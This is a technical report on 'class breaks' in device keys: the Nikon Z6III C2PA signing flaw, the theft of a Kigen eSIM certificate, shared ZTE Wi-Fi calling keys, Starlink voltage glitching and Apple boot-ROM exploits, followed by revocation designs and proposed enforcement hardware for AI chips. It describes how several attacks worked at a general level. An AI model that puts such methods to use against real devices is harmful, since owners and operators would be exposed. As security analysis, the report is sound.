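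The function can add the brightness of the two images together. A forger could cover the lens for the second shot, making it black so that it adds nothing. The signed picture would then be the same as the imported one. For example, a point with brightness 120 would stay at 120 + 0 = 120.

Horshack's first demonstration used a photograph of a screenshot. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) showed a more convincing case, a valid Nikon signature on an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture.

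Horshack exploited a mistake in the camera's program, and every Z6III with the new firmware had the same mistake. The private key never left the camera and the certificate was genuine, so a stronger cipher or better-protected key would not have stopped him. In the cost model, F was almost zero once Horshack had published the method. A forger needed a Z6III with a certificate, which cost about $2,700, and could then make any number of false photographs.

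Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service the next day. Later that month it told registered users that it would revoke every certificate issued so far (Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*).

The suspension did not stop all forgeries. It kept new users from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could go on signing as long as its owner did not connect it to Nikon Imaging Cloud, which would have deleted the certificate. Revocation should have dealt with these cameras, but PetaPixel found that online checking tools still accepted images from cameras whose certificates Nikon had revoked. The standard's software kit includes code to check for revocation, but websites have to use it. heise online's *Photo news* also said that Nikon could not solve the problem alone.

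At the end of March 2026, the newest entries in Nikon Rumors' archive on the subject were about the suspension and the revocation, and none mentioned the service returning. It is unclear whether Nikon has resumed it since.

### Revoking a key and revoking a model

After a leak, Google can revoke one batch key and continue to trust phones in other batches, because the attacker learned a secret and not a way to make every phone sign false statements. Nikon could not revoke selectively, even though its certificates could have identified a single camera, because any Z6III could produce a false photograph and nobody could tell from the signature whether the owner had used the multiple-exposure trick. Nikon therefore had to withdraw the certificates of honest photographers as well.

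Both companies can make honest owners' devices trusted again, but in different ways. Owners of a Z6III would need corrected firmware and a new certificate, which Nikon could supply online to cameras it had already sold. Phones with remote provisioning recover from a shared flaw in the same way. An older Android phone with a leaked key needs a new key, because its software is not faulty and a bug fix does not help.

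After a key leaks, trust is harder to restore in photographs than in phones. A bank checks a phone's attestation within seconds and can request a new one later, so Google's certificates can expire after two months. A newspaper may need to check a photograph years after it was taken, when the camera's certificate has expired or the maker has revoked it. A trusted timestamp, in which an independent service confirms that a signature existed by a certain time, can help by showing that the camera signed the image before a key leaked.

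Canon (2026) included such timestamps in a C2PA system that it announced in May 2026 for the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Timestamps would not have preserved trust in the signatures from Nikon's Z6III, because the camera had the flaw from the first day of Nikon's service.

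## eSIM chips and the Kigen certificate

Every eSIM chip has its own private key and certificate, as newer Android phones do, but a chip's certificate can be valid for a hundred years, compared with two months for a phone's. In 2025, researchers extracted the key from a single chip running Kigen's software. They could then download readable copies of subscriptions from nine mobile operators, because the operators' servers trusted every certified chip equally.

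### How a subscription reaches the chip

A SIM card holds a subscriber number and a secret key that only the card and the operator know. The phone uses the key to prove to the network whose subscription it is. The factory writes this data onto a plastic SIM card. An eSIM is a security chip fixed inside the phone, and the operator sends the same data over the internet as a file called a *profile*. The specifications come from the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators. Ahmed, Peltonen and colleagues (2022), in *Security Analysis of the Consumer Remote SIM Provisioning Protocol*, describe the usual procedure:

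1. The customer orders a plan, and the operator has a download server prepare a profile. The customer receives an *activation code*, often as a barcode to scan, with the server's address and a secret identifier for the profile.
2. The phone opens an encrypted connection to the server. The chip and the server exchange certificates and sign random numbers to prove that they hold the matching private keys.
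3. The server checks that the chip's manufacturer signed the chip's certificate and that the GSMA's root authority signed the manufacturer's. The chip checks the server's certificate against the same root.
4. The chip sends the secret identifier in a signed message, and the server finds the profile.
5. The chip and the server each create a temporary key pair, exchange the public halves with signatures, and calculate the same session keys from them.
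6. The server encrypts the profile with these keys. The phone passes it on without being able to read it, and the chip decrypts and stores it.

The server accepts any valid chip certificate under the common root. It can therefore verify that the recipient has a certified chip's private key, but not that the key is still inside the chip. In most cases it also can't determine in advance which chip will request a profile. An operator can register the chip's identification number with the order so that the server rejects every other chip, but the GSMA made this optional.

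Ahmed and colleagues used software to check a mathematical model of the procedure. In one scenario, an attacker had taken the private key out of his own phone's chip. If he could also break the encrypted connection in step 2, he could capture another customer's activation code and download that customer's profile in readable form. They recommended always registering the chip's number.

The GSMA declined, arguing in a 2024 reply with the same title as the paper, *Security Analysis of the Consumer Remote SIM Provisioning Protocol*, that its certification programme reduced the risk of compromised chips and that the opportunity for such attacks was "not significant". It left the decision about registration to each operator, because some customers order a plan before their phone arrives. Within a few months, someone extracted a key from a certified chip.

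### How the researchers got in

Security Explorations, the laboratory of the Polish company AG Security Research, started its eSIM research in July 2024 and spent about eight months on it. Adam Gowdiak published the result on 9 July 2025 in *eSIM security research (GSMA eUICC compromise and certificate theft)*. The attack combined a published secret with a flaw in Kigen's software.

SIM chips can run small programs written for Java Card, a reduced version of the Java programming language, and operators include such programs in their profiles. Installing one requires a key. The GSMA specified a standard test profile for checking phones' radios. Up to version 6, the specification included the profile's installation keys, so anyone could install a program on a chip where this profile was active. The GSMA's *Preventing the misuse of an eUICC Profile* (2025) acknowledged that an attacker could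 have done the same with any other profile whose keys they knew.

Java Card is supposed to confine each program to its own data. This depends on a *verifier*, which checks before a program runs that it uses every value correctly. For instance, a program must not treat one kind of data as another to reach memory outside its own area. Many SIM chips have only tens of kilobytes of working memory, which is generally thought too little to run the verifier. Whoever loads a program is expected to run the verifier on a computer first, but the chip doesn't check that they did. Security Explorations loaded an unverified program and used it to read the chip's memory. Kigen had built some checks into the chip, but the researchers found more than a hundred places where they failed.

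The researchers found the chip's private key and certificate in the memory. According to Security Explorations' *eSIM security*, they sent Kigen a cryptographic proof on 17 March 2025, and the company confirmed it three days later. Kigen's confirmation supports the central claim, although the researchers have withheld the technical details. They had planned to publish them in August 2025 but changed their minds after people connected with governments showed an interest.

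### What one certificate opened

The researchers then replaced the chip with software that presented its certificate, signed with its key and decrypted what the servers sent. The software worked with AT&T, Vodafone, O2, Orange, Bouygues Telecom, DTAC, China Mobile, CMHK and T-Mobile, and on servers run by IDEMIA and Thales, two of the largest makers of SIM cards. Only T-Mobile USA asked for the chip's number before activation. As far as the researchers could tell, no server detected that one chip's certificate was being used to collect subscriptions from operators in several countries.

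The researchers had bought all of these subscriptions themselves. Once a chip has requested a profile, the server ties the profile to that chip, so the stolen certificate should not open subscriptions that other people have already installed. An attacker would need an activation code that its owner had not yet used. It might be possible to guess one if a server used predictable codes, but the researchers did not try this because a successful guess would have taken a stranger's subscription.

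An attacker can buy a plan from any operator and read everything in the profile, including the subscriber's secret key, the keys the operator uses to manage the profile remotely, and the operator's own programs. If an operator uses the same management key in many profiles, one purchase exposes all of those profiles. Security Explorations found different keys in two profiles from Orange Poland, so reading one did not help with the other, but it warned that some operators might be less careful.

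They also added their own program to an Orange profile and installed the modified profile on another chip. Calls and messages worked normally, and they saw no way for the operator to detect the change.

On 4 July 2025 the researchers tested a copied subscription by installing the same Orange Poland profile on two chips and putting them in two Samsung phones. The first phone worked normally until they switched on the second, which then received all calls and text messages. When they switched the second phone off, the first could receive calls again after reconnecting to the network, but it never got the messages that had gone to the copy. They confirmed that the copy could be used against a Gmail account, because Google sends login codes by text message.

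The researchers used their own subscription, an extra one that mirrors a customer's main number. The main SIM card still received copies of the messages, which might alert a victim. To attack a stranger this way, someone would have to use the activation code before the stranger did, or get a malicious program onto the stranger's chip, where it could read every operator's profiles.

### The dispute over severity

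Kigen paid the researchers $30,000 for their work and a 90-day silence. The two sides nevertheless describe the problem very differently:

| | Kigen | Security Explorations |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | The GSMA's test profile | Flaws in Kigen's Java Card software |
| Access needed | Physical access to the chip and public keys | Knowledge of the keys; an attack over the mobile network is possible |
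| Chips affected | One version, intended for development | At least one more version, possibly all |
| Severity | Medium | Critical, 9.1 out of 10 |

SecurityWeek reported the medium rating, which Kigen had adjusted for its chips' operating conditions. Kigen's unadjusted score was 7.1, which counts as high. The researchers reached 9.1 by assuming that an attacker could install the program by text message, which they had only simulated on a card in their laboratory.

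Kigen told The Hacker News (*eSIM Vulnerability*, 2025) that an attacker must force the chip into a test mode, in which it has no connection to a mobile network, and that not all products allow this. These limits matter for attacks on a customer's phone, but much less for the theft of a certificate, because the attacker can buy any vulnerable chip and so have physical access to it. The servers accept that chip's certificate as readily as any other.

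The evidence supports the researchers' account of the cause. *Security issue with test profiles (e.g. GSMA TS.48)*, a notice from the card seller 9eSIM to its customers, attributed the problem to an ambiguity in the specification, much as Kigen had. 9eSIM's support staff had told Security Explorations' researchers that the cards they bought in May 2025 were unaffected. On 23 July the researchers tested one and found the same Java Card flaws, in a software version that Kigen had not listed. Anyone with another profile's keys could still exploit the flaws after the test profile was removed from such a card.

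Some manufacturers' chips were less exposed than others. In written answers reproduced in Security Explorations' *GSMA Inquiry Around eUICC / eSA Certification Scheme*, the GSMA pointed out that some chips have protections that would stop certain attacks. A test on a chip from the German company Giesecke+Devrient supported this. The researchers could install their program on it through the test profile, but the method they had used to break into the Kigen chip did not work directly.

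### Patches and test profiles

Kigen's security bulletin *KGNSB-07-2025* (2025) describes two measures. A software update sent to chips in the field blocks the installation of programs in test profiles and adds checks to the Java Card software. New test profiles leave out the installation keys unless a customer asks for them, in which case each profile gets random keys. Kigen told Security Explorations that it had updated millions of chips.

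The GSMA published version 7 of the test profile, with the same restrictions, on 18 June 2025 and told manufacturers to remove older versions from phones on sale. It also recommended that operators run the verifier on every program. According to Kigen, future specifications will require this.

Harald Welte, a telecommunications engineer, argued in *Security Issues regarding GSMA eSIMs / eUICCs + Javacard* (2025) that new test keys block only one route of attack. Java Card came from banking, where only the bank that issues a card can load programs onto it, and the bank has every reason to check them. Plastic SIM cards worked the same way. An eSIM chip, however, holds profiles from several operators, each with its own installation keys, and one operator may not act in the others' interests. Welte wanted the GSMA to require a verifier on the chip or remove Java Card from eSIMs. Security Explorations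 counted 44 accredited sites that could prepare profiles for any chip.

Only Kigen's customers could test its update. When the researchers asked for a copy, Kigen offered to collect their cards by courier, patch them and send them back. On 28 July 2025 the researchers reported a second problem: Kigen's firmware contains three symmetric keys that protect its update mechanism, which may leave its chips with the same weakness as the Philips Hue lamps. They had also found another key that was identical in Kigen chips sold under different brands. In August they confirmed that they could overwrite firmware on a chip they had physical access to, and said that Kigen had not answered their report after more than four weeks. Gowdiak advised customers to ask Kigen which shared keys its chips contained.

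### What happened to the certificates

Kigen mentioned no revocation in its bulletin, and Security Explorations did not know whether the company had revoked any certificates.

Revoking the researchers' chip would be simple, because they had identified it. But nobody can tell which other vulnerable chips somebody may have opened before the update. To be certain of blocking them all, Kigen would have to replace the keys and certificates in millions of chips, and every download server would have to refuse the old ones. The GSMA can also revoke the manufacturer's certificate, which takes one entry on a list but affects all chips under it, just as revoking an Android batch key affects honest owners' phones. After that, existing subscriptions should keep working, because the network checks the key in the profile, not the chip's certificate, but owners could not download new ones.

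The GSMA's current policy, *SGP.14 v2.3* (2026), provides for signed lists of revoked certificates. In March 2026, Kigen announced that its eSIM products had passed the GSMA's security certification (IoT Now's *Kigen GSMA eSA certified eSIMs bring security patching at scale* (2026)). Its chips for cars later passed too, according to Telecompaper's *Kigen's new automotive eSIMS gain GSMA eUICC security certification*. How much this proves depends on what the laboratories now test. In June 2025, the GSMA conceded that the Java Card flaws were outside the scheme's scope, which it was reconsidering.

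### Limiting what one identity can request

Kigen's chips did not share a private key, but one stolen key worked at nine operators. The harm from a stolen identity depends on what it lets its holder request, and a certified chip could request a profile from any operator in the world, any number of times, for a century.

Registering the chip's number with each order would make a stolen activation code useless. Ahmed and colleagues admitted that asking customers for the number is inconvenient, though an operator's app could send it automatically. Registration would not stop an attacker from ordering a plan for the compromised chip and reading the profile. Operators can make such reading harmless only by using different keys in every profile and keeping anything sensitive out of their programs, as Security Explorations recommended.

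Limiting the number of downloads per chip would help against bulk collection. According to the researchers, the GSMA counts more than 500 mobile operators that use eSIMs or could. At an illustrative $10 per plan, an attacker with one stolen certificate could collect a profile from each of 500 operators for $5,000. If the servers together allowed each chip only five downloads, the attacker would need keys from 100 chips. The added expense depends on the per-device cost c. By June 2025, Security Explorations had a program that automatically extracted the key from a vulnerable Kigen chip, which makes c little more than the price of a card. If extracting each key took weeks of laboratory work, the same limit would be a serious obstacle.

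Operators would have to cooperate to enforce such a limit. Each of the nine operators saw only its own few downloads, which looked like an ordinary customer's. Google can count the certificates it issues to a phone because it receives every request. A limit per chip would also work only if attackers could not create new chip identities. The researchers counted 74 accredited sites that can issue these identities, and a thief with a manufacturer's signing key could make a new one for every request.

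## What the cases share, and what per-device keys and revocation change

The table lists class breaks in fourteen products or product families, from pay-television cards to eSIM chips. The times are approximate and run from the start of sales to the first public break.

| Case | What was shared | Where it was stored | How attackers got it | Time to break | Recovery | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
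| Pay-television cards | Secrets behind the picture keys | Every subscriber's card | Opening cards | A few years | Yes, with new cards | Broadcaster |
| DVD (CSS) | A few dozen player keys | Every player | Reading one program, then calculating the rest | 3 years | No | Film studios |
| HDCP 1 | Master key | No device, but about forty device keys reveal it | Algebra on about 50 device keys | 10 years | Only in new devices | Buyers of new equipment |
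| AACS software players | Device keys of one program | Every copy of the program | Reading the computer's memory | Under 1 year | Yes, for new discs | Users of the program; studios, for old discs |
| KeeLoq | Manufacturer key | Every receiver of a brand | Measuring power consumption | Over 10 years | Only by replacing parts | Owners |
| Volkswagen remotes | One key per generation | Every car and remote | Copying a control unit's firmware | 6 to 11 years | Only by replacing parts | Owners |
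| Philips Hue | Firmware key | Every lamp | Measuring power consumption | 4 years | Partial | Philips |
| PlayStation 3 | Trust in Sony's signing keys | Sony only | Calculation from signatures | 4 years | Only in new consoles | Sony |
| Siemens S7 | Private key | Every controller of a family | Reading memory through a software flaw | 9 years | Yes, with new firmware and converted projects | Plant owners |
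| Rockwell Logix | Key that identified Rockwell's software | The programming software | Reading it from the software | Not known | No patch, only added protection | Plant owners |
| Android batch keys | Signing key | Large batches of phones | Leaks or extraction | Varies | Yes, by revoking the batch | Honest owners in the batch |
| Canon and Nikon, 2010–11 | Signing key, one per model at Canon | The cameras | Copying the firmware (Canon) | 4 to 5 years | None for Canon cameras already sold | Photographers and agencies |
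| Nikon Z6III, 2025 | Software flaw, no key | Every camera with the new firmware | Trying out a camera function | One week | Service suspended | Photographers |
| Kigen eSIM chips | Software flaws, and servers' trust in any certified chip | Every chip of at least two versions | Loading an unchecked program | Not known | Update sent, but old certificates may still work | Kigen |

### What the cases have in common

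Attackers rarely had to defeat a good cipher. CSS was the only system in the table whose encryption was weak enough to decide the outcome. Elsewhere, attackers mostly read the secret out of a program, a firmware file or a device's memory. They recovered the KeeLoq and Hue lamp secrets by measuring power consumption, and calculated the HDCP and PlayStation 3 secrets from other numbers. Pay-television pirates opened chips, but none of the later accounts describes an attack that depended on this, so chips that were harder to open would have changed little.

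Seven of the eleven cases with a known interval fell within about five years. The longer intervals do not show better protection. Crosby and colleagues described the attack on HDCP in 2001, nine years before anyone published the master key. Cars and industrial controllers often stay in service for more than ten years, so even a secret that holds for nine years will fail while many of them are still in use.

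A maker could recover if it could send new data to whatever checked the key and could shut out the attacker without shutting out honest owners. Pay-television companies could post new cards to their subscribers. AACS LA could change the data on every new disc while the software companies sent out new keys. Volkswagen met neither condition, because the cars had no simple way to receive updates and every honest remote used the same key as the attacker. Even after a recovery, the old secret remains public. Claroty wrote that anyone with the Siemens key could compromise the whole product line "in an irreparable way". That is true of the old key, so Siemens could only add a new system and leave owners to switch to it.

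In nine of the fourteen cases, customers bore at least part of the loss, though they had no say in the design. This may explain why manufacturers kept choosing shared keys. A shared key saves the maker money and its customers trouble from the first day, while the losses come years later and fall mostly on people other than the maker.

The cases differ most in what an attacker still has to do after the break. A class break means the attacker no longer has to extract each device's key, but he may still have to reach each device. A film pirate needs only one working key, since everyone can then copy the film. A car thief with Volkswagen's key has to wait near each car, and an attacker with the Siemens key has to get into each plant's network.

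### Shared keys in Wi-Fi calling

Manufacturers still ship products with shared keys. When a phone makes a call over Wi-Fi, it sets up an encrypted tunnel through the internet to a gateway at the mobile operator. *Diffie-Hellman Picture Show* (Gegenhuber, Holzbauer and colleagues, 2024) reported that gateways at 275 operators responded to test connections. Thirteen operators in Asia, central Europe and South America, with an estimated 140 million subscribers, used the same ten private keys.

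The phone and the gateway agree on a key by a method called Diffie–Hellman, using a prime p and a number g that everyone knows:

1. The gateway picks a secret number a and sends A = gᵃ mod p.
2. The phone picks a secret number b and sends B = gᵇ mod p.
3. The gateway calculates Bᵃ mod p and the phone calculates Aᵇ mod p. Both get the same number, K, from which they derive the encryption keys.

With p = 101, g = 2, a = 7 and b = 10, the gateway sends 27, the phone sends 14, and both compute K = 6. An eavesdropper sees only 27 and 14, and with numbers of realistic size he cannot work out K. If he already knows a = 7, he can calculate 14⁷ mod 101 = 6 as easily as the gateway does.

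To save computing time, a gateway may keep the same secret value a for a short while. The researchers connected about 500 times and found that the thirteen operators' gateways instead chose a at random from ten fixed values. They traced these keys to the Chinese manufacturer ZTE, which made at least three of the gateways and was connected by press releases with all but one of the operators. Because the operators shared the keys, each could decrypt the others' tunnels, as could the manufacturer, an agency that seized the keys, or possibly someone who bought a used gateway.

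An attacker without access to a gateway could also have calculated the keys. The gateways used the same secret numbers with primes of different lengths, including a 768-bit prime that researchers had considered within reach of a determined academic group since 2015. Anyone who recovered a secret number from an exchange with the short prime could use it against exchanges with the longer ones.

Subscribers could not have noticed this, because a phone normally connects to only one operator and cannot compare its keys with another's. The repair was much easier than for lamps or cars, because the secrets were in at least 15 gateways that the operators controlled. The manufacturer supplied a fix, and nobody had to replace a phone.

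### Design rules

The most basic rule is that no device should hold a secret that lets someone forge or decrypt data for other devices. Volkswagen's remotes and the Hue lamps broke this rule. The PlayStation 3 met it, since no console contained Sony's private key, but failed because Sony made a mistake when signing. Canon's third system shows that the verifier matters too, since its verifier let someone with one camera's secret forge data for any other camera.

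Each device should also generate its own key from random numbers on its chip, so that nobody can calculate it from a master key. KeeLoq remotes and HDCP 1 devices had individual keys, but in both systems attackers got hold of the master key behind them. Newer Android phones generate their permanent key in the factory and hand over only the public half. The drawback is that nobody can recreate a lost key, so somebody has to register a replacement remote or controller as a new device.

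If the authority keeps only public keys, it can also recover from a break-in at its own offices. Pay television traditionally lacked this protection. Roelse explains in *A New Key Establishment Protocol and its Application in Pay-TV Systems* that in earlier designs, the decoder's chip started with a value it could not change, which depended on the authority's secret. If someone stole that secret, every decoder had to be replaced.

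Roelse, who worked for the pay-television supplier Irdeto, designed a system that avoids this:

1. Each chip has its own private key. The authority stores the matching public key and issues a certificate for it.
2. The broadcaster generates a long-term key for each chip, encrypts it with the chip's public key and signs the result. The chip checks the signature and that the message is meant for it.
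3. Every five to ten seconds, the decoder passes its chip a new random number, encrypted with the long-term key.
4. The chip calculates a hash of the random number and the broadcaster's public key, and uses the result to decrypt the picture.

The chip does not need a built-in key to recognise the broadcaster. A pirate can sign messages with his own key pair, but the chip includes his public key in the hash and so gets the wrong picture key. If thieves stole every secret from the authority and the broadcasters, the authority could create a new signing key and issue new certificates for the same chips, and the broadcasters could send out new long-term keys. All of this works with decoders that cannot send anything back. Roelse's argument that the design is secure depends on the ciphers being unbroken and the chips' private keys staying secret, so the design has the same weakness as any other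 if pirates extract keys from the chips. A European standard adopted the design in 2017.

Certificates let a verifier check a device without holding any secret, but each device needs its own certificate. Siemens gave a whole family of controllers one key pair, so a correct answer did not identify a particular controller. The eSIM servers relied on individual certificates but could not detect that someone had extracted a private key from its chip.

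A certificate should expire as soon as the product allows. A thief can use a newer Android phone's certificate only briefly, while an eSIM chip's certificate stays valid much longer. But frequent renewal requires a connection to the issuer, which a garage door, unlike a phone, usually lacks.

Finally, a device's identity should give access only to what one honest device needs. Kigen's chips did not meet this standard, because one chip's certificate was enough to collect subscriptions from nine operators. A satellite internet service is a more encouraging example.

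### One broken Starlink terminal

*Glitched on Earth by Humans* (Wouters, 2022) describes how Wouters took control of a Starlink user terminal, the dish that connects a customer to SpaceX's satellites, by disturbing a chip's power supply. Fortune (2022) put the cost of his device at $25. He had earlier helped to break Toyota's immobilisers, also by disturbing a chip's power supply.

When the terminal starts, a program in the processor's read-only memory loads a certificate for the next program and checks the certificate's signature. It then loads that program and checks that its hash matches the one in the certificate. Wouters prepared a certificate with the correct hash of his own program and an invalid signature. During the signature check, he briefly connected the processor's supply voltage to ground, which made the processor skip the check.

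SpaceX had prepared for such attacks, and in some attempts a later check detected the interference and stopped the start-up. In a simulation, skipping two instructions in a row got past the protections but skipping one did not, though Wouters thought the real fault probably worked differently. He also had to switch off some of the board's capacitors during the attack, because they smooth the voltage, and switch them back on afterwards because the later stages needed them.

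Wouters replaced his laboratory equipment with a small circuit board that anyone can solder to a terminal, and published the design. SpaceX responded with an update that permanently disabled the terminal's diagnostic output, which the board used to time the disturbance. He changed the board to take its timing from the memory chip instead. According to the blog Behind the Black, Wouters said the update made the attack harder but did not remove the underlying flaw.

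The terminals shared the flaw, and Wouters expected the attack to work on every version. But each terminal has its own private key in a separate security chip, and needs that key to connect to SpaceX's servers. Wouters did not report extracting it. He used the chip to prove the terminal's identity to the servers, and could then download firmware updates with his own software. Apparently he could use that identity only with the chip at hand.

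A statement from Starlink explains that SpaceX assumes attackers will eventually break into some terminals, since it sells them to anyone. It treats every terminal as untrusted:

- A terminal can ask for a change in its own path through the network, but not in another customer's.
- It cannot reach other terminals through the control network.
- Satellites pass on customers' traffic in encrypted form and cannot read it.
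- If SpaceX notices misuse, it can revoke that terminal's certificate.

SpaceX concluded that the attack did not expose other customers' information or let a terminal attack the rest of the network. The company was assessing its own system, but Wouters similarly wrote that full control of a terminal "does not immediately lead to an attack that scales". He also noted that this control gives access to parts of the network that ordinary customers cannot reach, where further research might find other flaws.

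The per-device cost c also stayed well above zero. An attacker has to take each terminal apart and attach the board, and the published method did not work for everyone. During a six-month internship at the security company Quarkslab, a student tried to break into a terminal by fault injection and failed. He had to run the terminal's software on an emulator until SpaceX gave him a terminal with full access.

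### Three ways to revoke a key

A revocation list names the keys or certificates that verifiers should refuse. A broadcast header, such as the media key block on an AACS disc, comes with the content and prevents revoked devices from reading it. An issuer can revoke a short-lived certificate without an announcement by not renewing it.

| | List | Broadcast header | Short-lived certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
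| Examples | HDCP, Android's list of revoked keys | AACS | Android's remote key provisioning |
| Does the authority have to know which key leaked? | Yes | Yes, or at least which group of devices it came from | Not for a key that soon expires, but yes for the permanent key behind it |
| What connection is needed? | Each verifier has to receive the current list | None, because the header comes with the content | Each device has to reach the issuer regularly |
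| What happens offline? | A verifier with an old list accepts the leaked key | Revocation works, but older content stays readable | An honest device stops working when its certificate expires |

Revocation lists are simple, but they fail without anyone noticing. A verifier that ignores the list or has an old copy keeps accepting the leaked key, as websites did with Nikon's revoked certificates. A strict verifier could refuse every device when it cannot get a current list, but then a network failure locks out everyone.

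An AACS player cannot ignore the header, because it needs the same data to decrypt the film. But the method works only if the device needs something new from the authority each time, such as the key to a new film. A car door gives access to something that is already there, so the manufacturer has nothing to encrypt.

Short-lived certificates limit the damage from leaks that nobody discovers. If a certificate lasts two months and a thief copies its key at a random moment, he can use it for about a month on average. But every device then depends on the issuer. If Google's servers failed for long enough, the certificates on legitimate phones would expire too, and a phone that has been in a drawer for a year has to go online before it can attest. If a thief has a device's permanent key, the issuer also has to know which device to refuse, or it will keep renewing his certificates.

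The methods can be used together. Google uses short-lived certificates for newer phones and keeps its revocation list for older ones and for emergencies. All three methods spare honest owners only if the leaked key belongs to a single device, because revoking a batch key shuts out everyone in the batch.

### What per-device keys leave open

An attacker who can run their own program on a device may not need its key. In September 2019, a hacker called axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on a flaw in SecureROM, the first program that runs when an iPhone starts. Apple stores SecureROM in read-only memory on the processor, so no update can change it. According to Hatleback, Dormann and Manion of the CERT Coordination Center, the flaw affected chips from the A5 to the A11, which Apple used in the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X and in some iPads, watches and television boxes. SecureROM kept using memory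 it had already released, which let an attacker take control of the device through a USB cable. The only certain remedy they knew of was replacing the device with one that had a different chip.

In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published a similar method, usbliter8, for the A12 and A13. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) reported that these devices would also stay vulnerable permanently. Together, the two methods cover nine successive generations of Apple's main phone chip. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* explained that the A14 and later chips seem to set up the relevant memory protection correctly, which blocks this attack.

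Separate keys would not have prevented either attack, but keeping secrets apart from the main processor limited both. An attacker using checkm8 has to hold the phone and connect it to a computer in a special recovery mode, and the changes disappear when the phone restarts. Hatleback and colleagues added that the attacker still cannot read data protected by the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, without the owner's PIN or fingerprint. Paradigm Shift said much the same about usbliter8, though it warned that control of the first program could open the way to further attacks. In the cost model, F was the work of finding the flaw, and c is now little more than a cable and access to the phone. A thief with one phone therefore gains control of that phone but gets no secret that works on others.

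Chips of the same type also have the same layout, so an attacker can reuse the laser method of Krachenfels and colleagues on one chip after another. They explained that protecting the memory where the key is stored does not prevent this, because the chip has to load the key into ordinary memory cells to use it, and a laser scan can read it there. Some encryption circuits never clear the key from these cells, which leaves it exposed for as long as the chip has power. Clearing it promptly helps only if the attacker cannot stop the chip's clock while the key is loaded. Separate keys remain valuable against laser scanning because it still costs far more per device than a USB cable.

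The authority that signs device certificates is another single point of failure. A thief who steals its signing key can issue certificates for devices that never existed, and the same is true of a manufacturer's key for eSIM chips. The factory's records need the same protection. Google relies on phone makers' records of public keys, so anyone who could add entries to them could invent phones without stealing a signing key. SpaceX ranked preventing invented identities first among its requirements for a terminal's identity, ahead of making the identity hard to copy. Roelse's design can recover from the theft of a signing key, but only if the authority still knows which public keys belong to genuine chips.

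Finally, revocation starts with someone noticing that a key has been copied. The copy produces the same signatures as the original, so people have to look for signs of its use, such as a Volkswagen remote that stops working or a phone that requests too many certificates.

Some copies leave no such sign. In pay television, a pirate may take picture keys from a paying subscriber's chip and send them to other people. The broadcaster can trace that chip much as AACS LA can trace a leaked player key. But a pirate can also modify a chip so that it accepts picture keys from elsewhere. Roelse thought that identifying such a chip might be impossible, because it only receives keys. His defence was to force pirates to break into every such chip separately, so that each pirate viewer needs his own opened chip.

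## Enforcement hardware for AI chips

Cracking one AI chip gives an attacker only that chip's computing power, which cannot be copied like a film. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, so an attacker training one without permission has to crack thousands of chips. Separate keys therefore give more protection on AI chips than they did on film discs, as long as each additional chip stays hard to crack.

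Since 2023, researchers have proposed AI chips that enforce rules on their owners, for instance by running only with a licence or by proving which country they are in. The main use would be export control, and some researchers also want such chips for treaties on AI development. The owner, who may be a government, keeps the chip in its own building and can buy spares to experiment on.

### What the proposals would build

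*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) sets the most demanding goal. Dangerous equipment, such as a DNA synthesiser or a military drone, would act only if a "provable contract" allowed it, meaning a program that specifies precise conditions for each action. The contracts would run on secure hardware, and people could change a contract only under the terms of another. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Apple's Secure Enclave as an existing step in this direction, and they also want mathematical proofs that the hardware resists attack. Such a proof covers only the attacks included in its model of the adversary. For example, a proof that the program in a KeeLoq receiver was correct would not have revealed that the chip's power consumption gave away the key.

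*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed operating licences that a chip's owner has to renew. They thought that many chips already had much of the necessary security hardware, but that it needed strengthening against owners with physical access. They expected this work to take 18 months to four years, and the new chips to take another four years to become widespread. A summary with the same title by IAPS, an institute that collaborated on the report, lists a recommendation that the US Commerce Department reward chip companies for the work with advance market commitments.

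A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND examined two mechanisms. With *offline licensing*, a chip does a limited amount of work per licence. With a "fixed set", chips communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of others, so nobody can combine them into a large cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar limit on how many chips an owner can connect.

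An offline licence can work as follows:

1. The owner sends the authority the chip's serial number and a random number that the chip has just generated.
2. The authority signs a statement that this chip may do a certain amount of work.
3. The owner loads the statement into the chip, by network or from a USB stick.
4. The chip checks the signature, the serial number and the random number.
5. It counts down the allowance as it works, and stops or slows down at zero.

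The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice. The scheme is called offline because the chip never has to connect directly to the authority.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips with a firmware update, perhaps within a year. The chips would need three common features. *Firmware verification* blocks software that the manufacturer has not signed, so the owner cannot install a version without the licence check. *Rollback protection* blocks older signed versions, which parts of the PlayStation 3 accepted. *Secure non-volatile memory* keeps its contents without power, so switching the chip off does not reset the record of used licences. Petrie claimed only that this could "partially" solve the problem. He suggested that manufacturers might accept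 it because they could then sell to customers that export rules would otherwise exclude.

Firmware runs the whole check in one place, where a single well-timed fault might skip it, as happened in the Starlink terminal. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a later paper by the same researcher, describes a design that instead spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block independently checks for a current licence, so disabling one leaves the others in place.

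Other designs protect the chip with an enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design known as FlexHEG, in which a second processor beside the AI chip enforces rules that can change over time. A tamper-proof enclosure holds both processors and the memory. If somebody tries to open it, the chip erases its secrets, including the private key with which it signs statements about itself. Without this key, the chip can't prove anything about itself, but it can still calculate. The paper therefore proposes an optional second response, which permanently disables the chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

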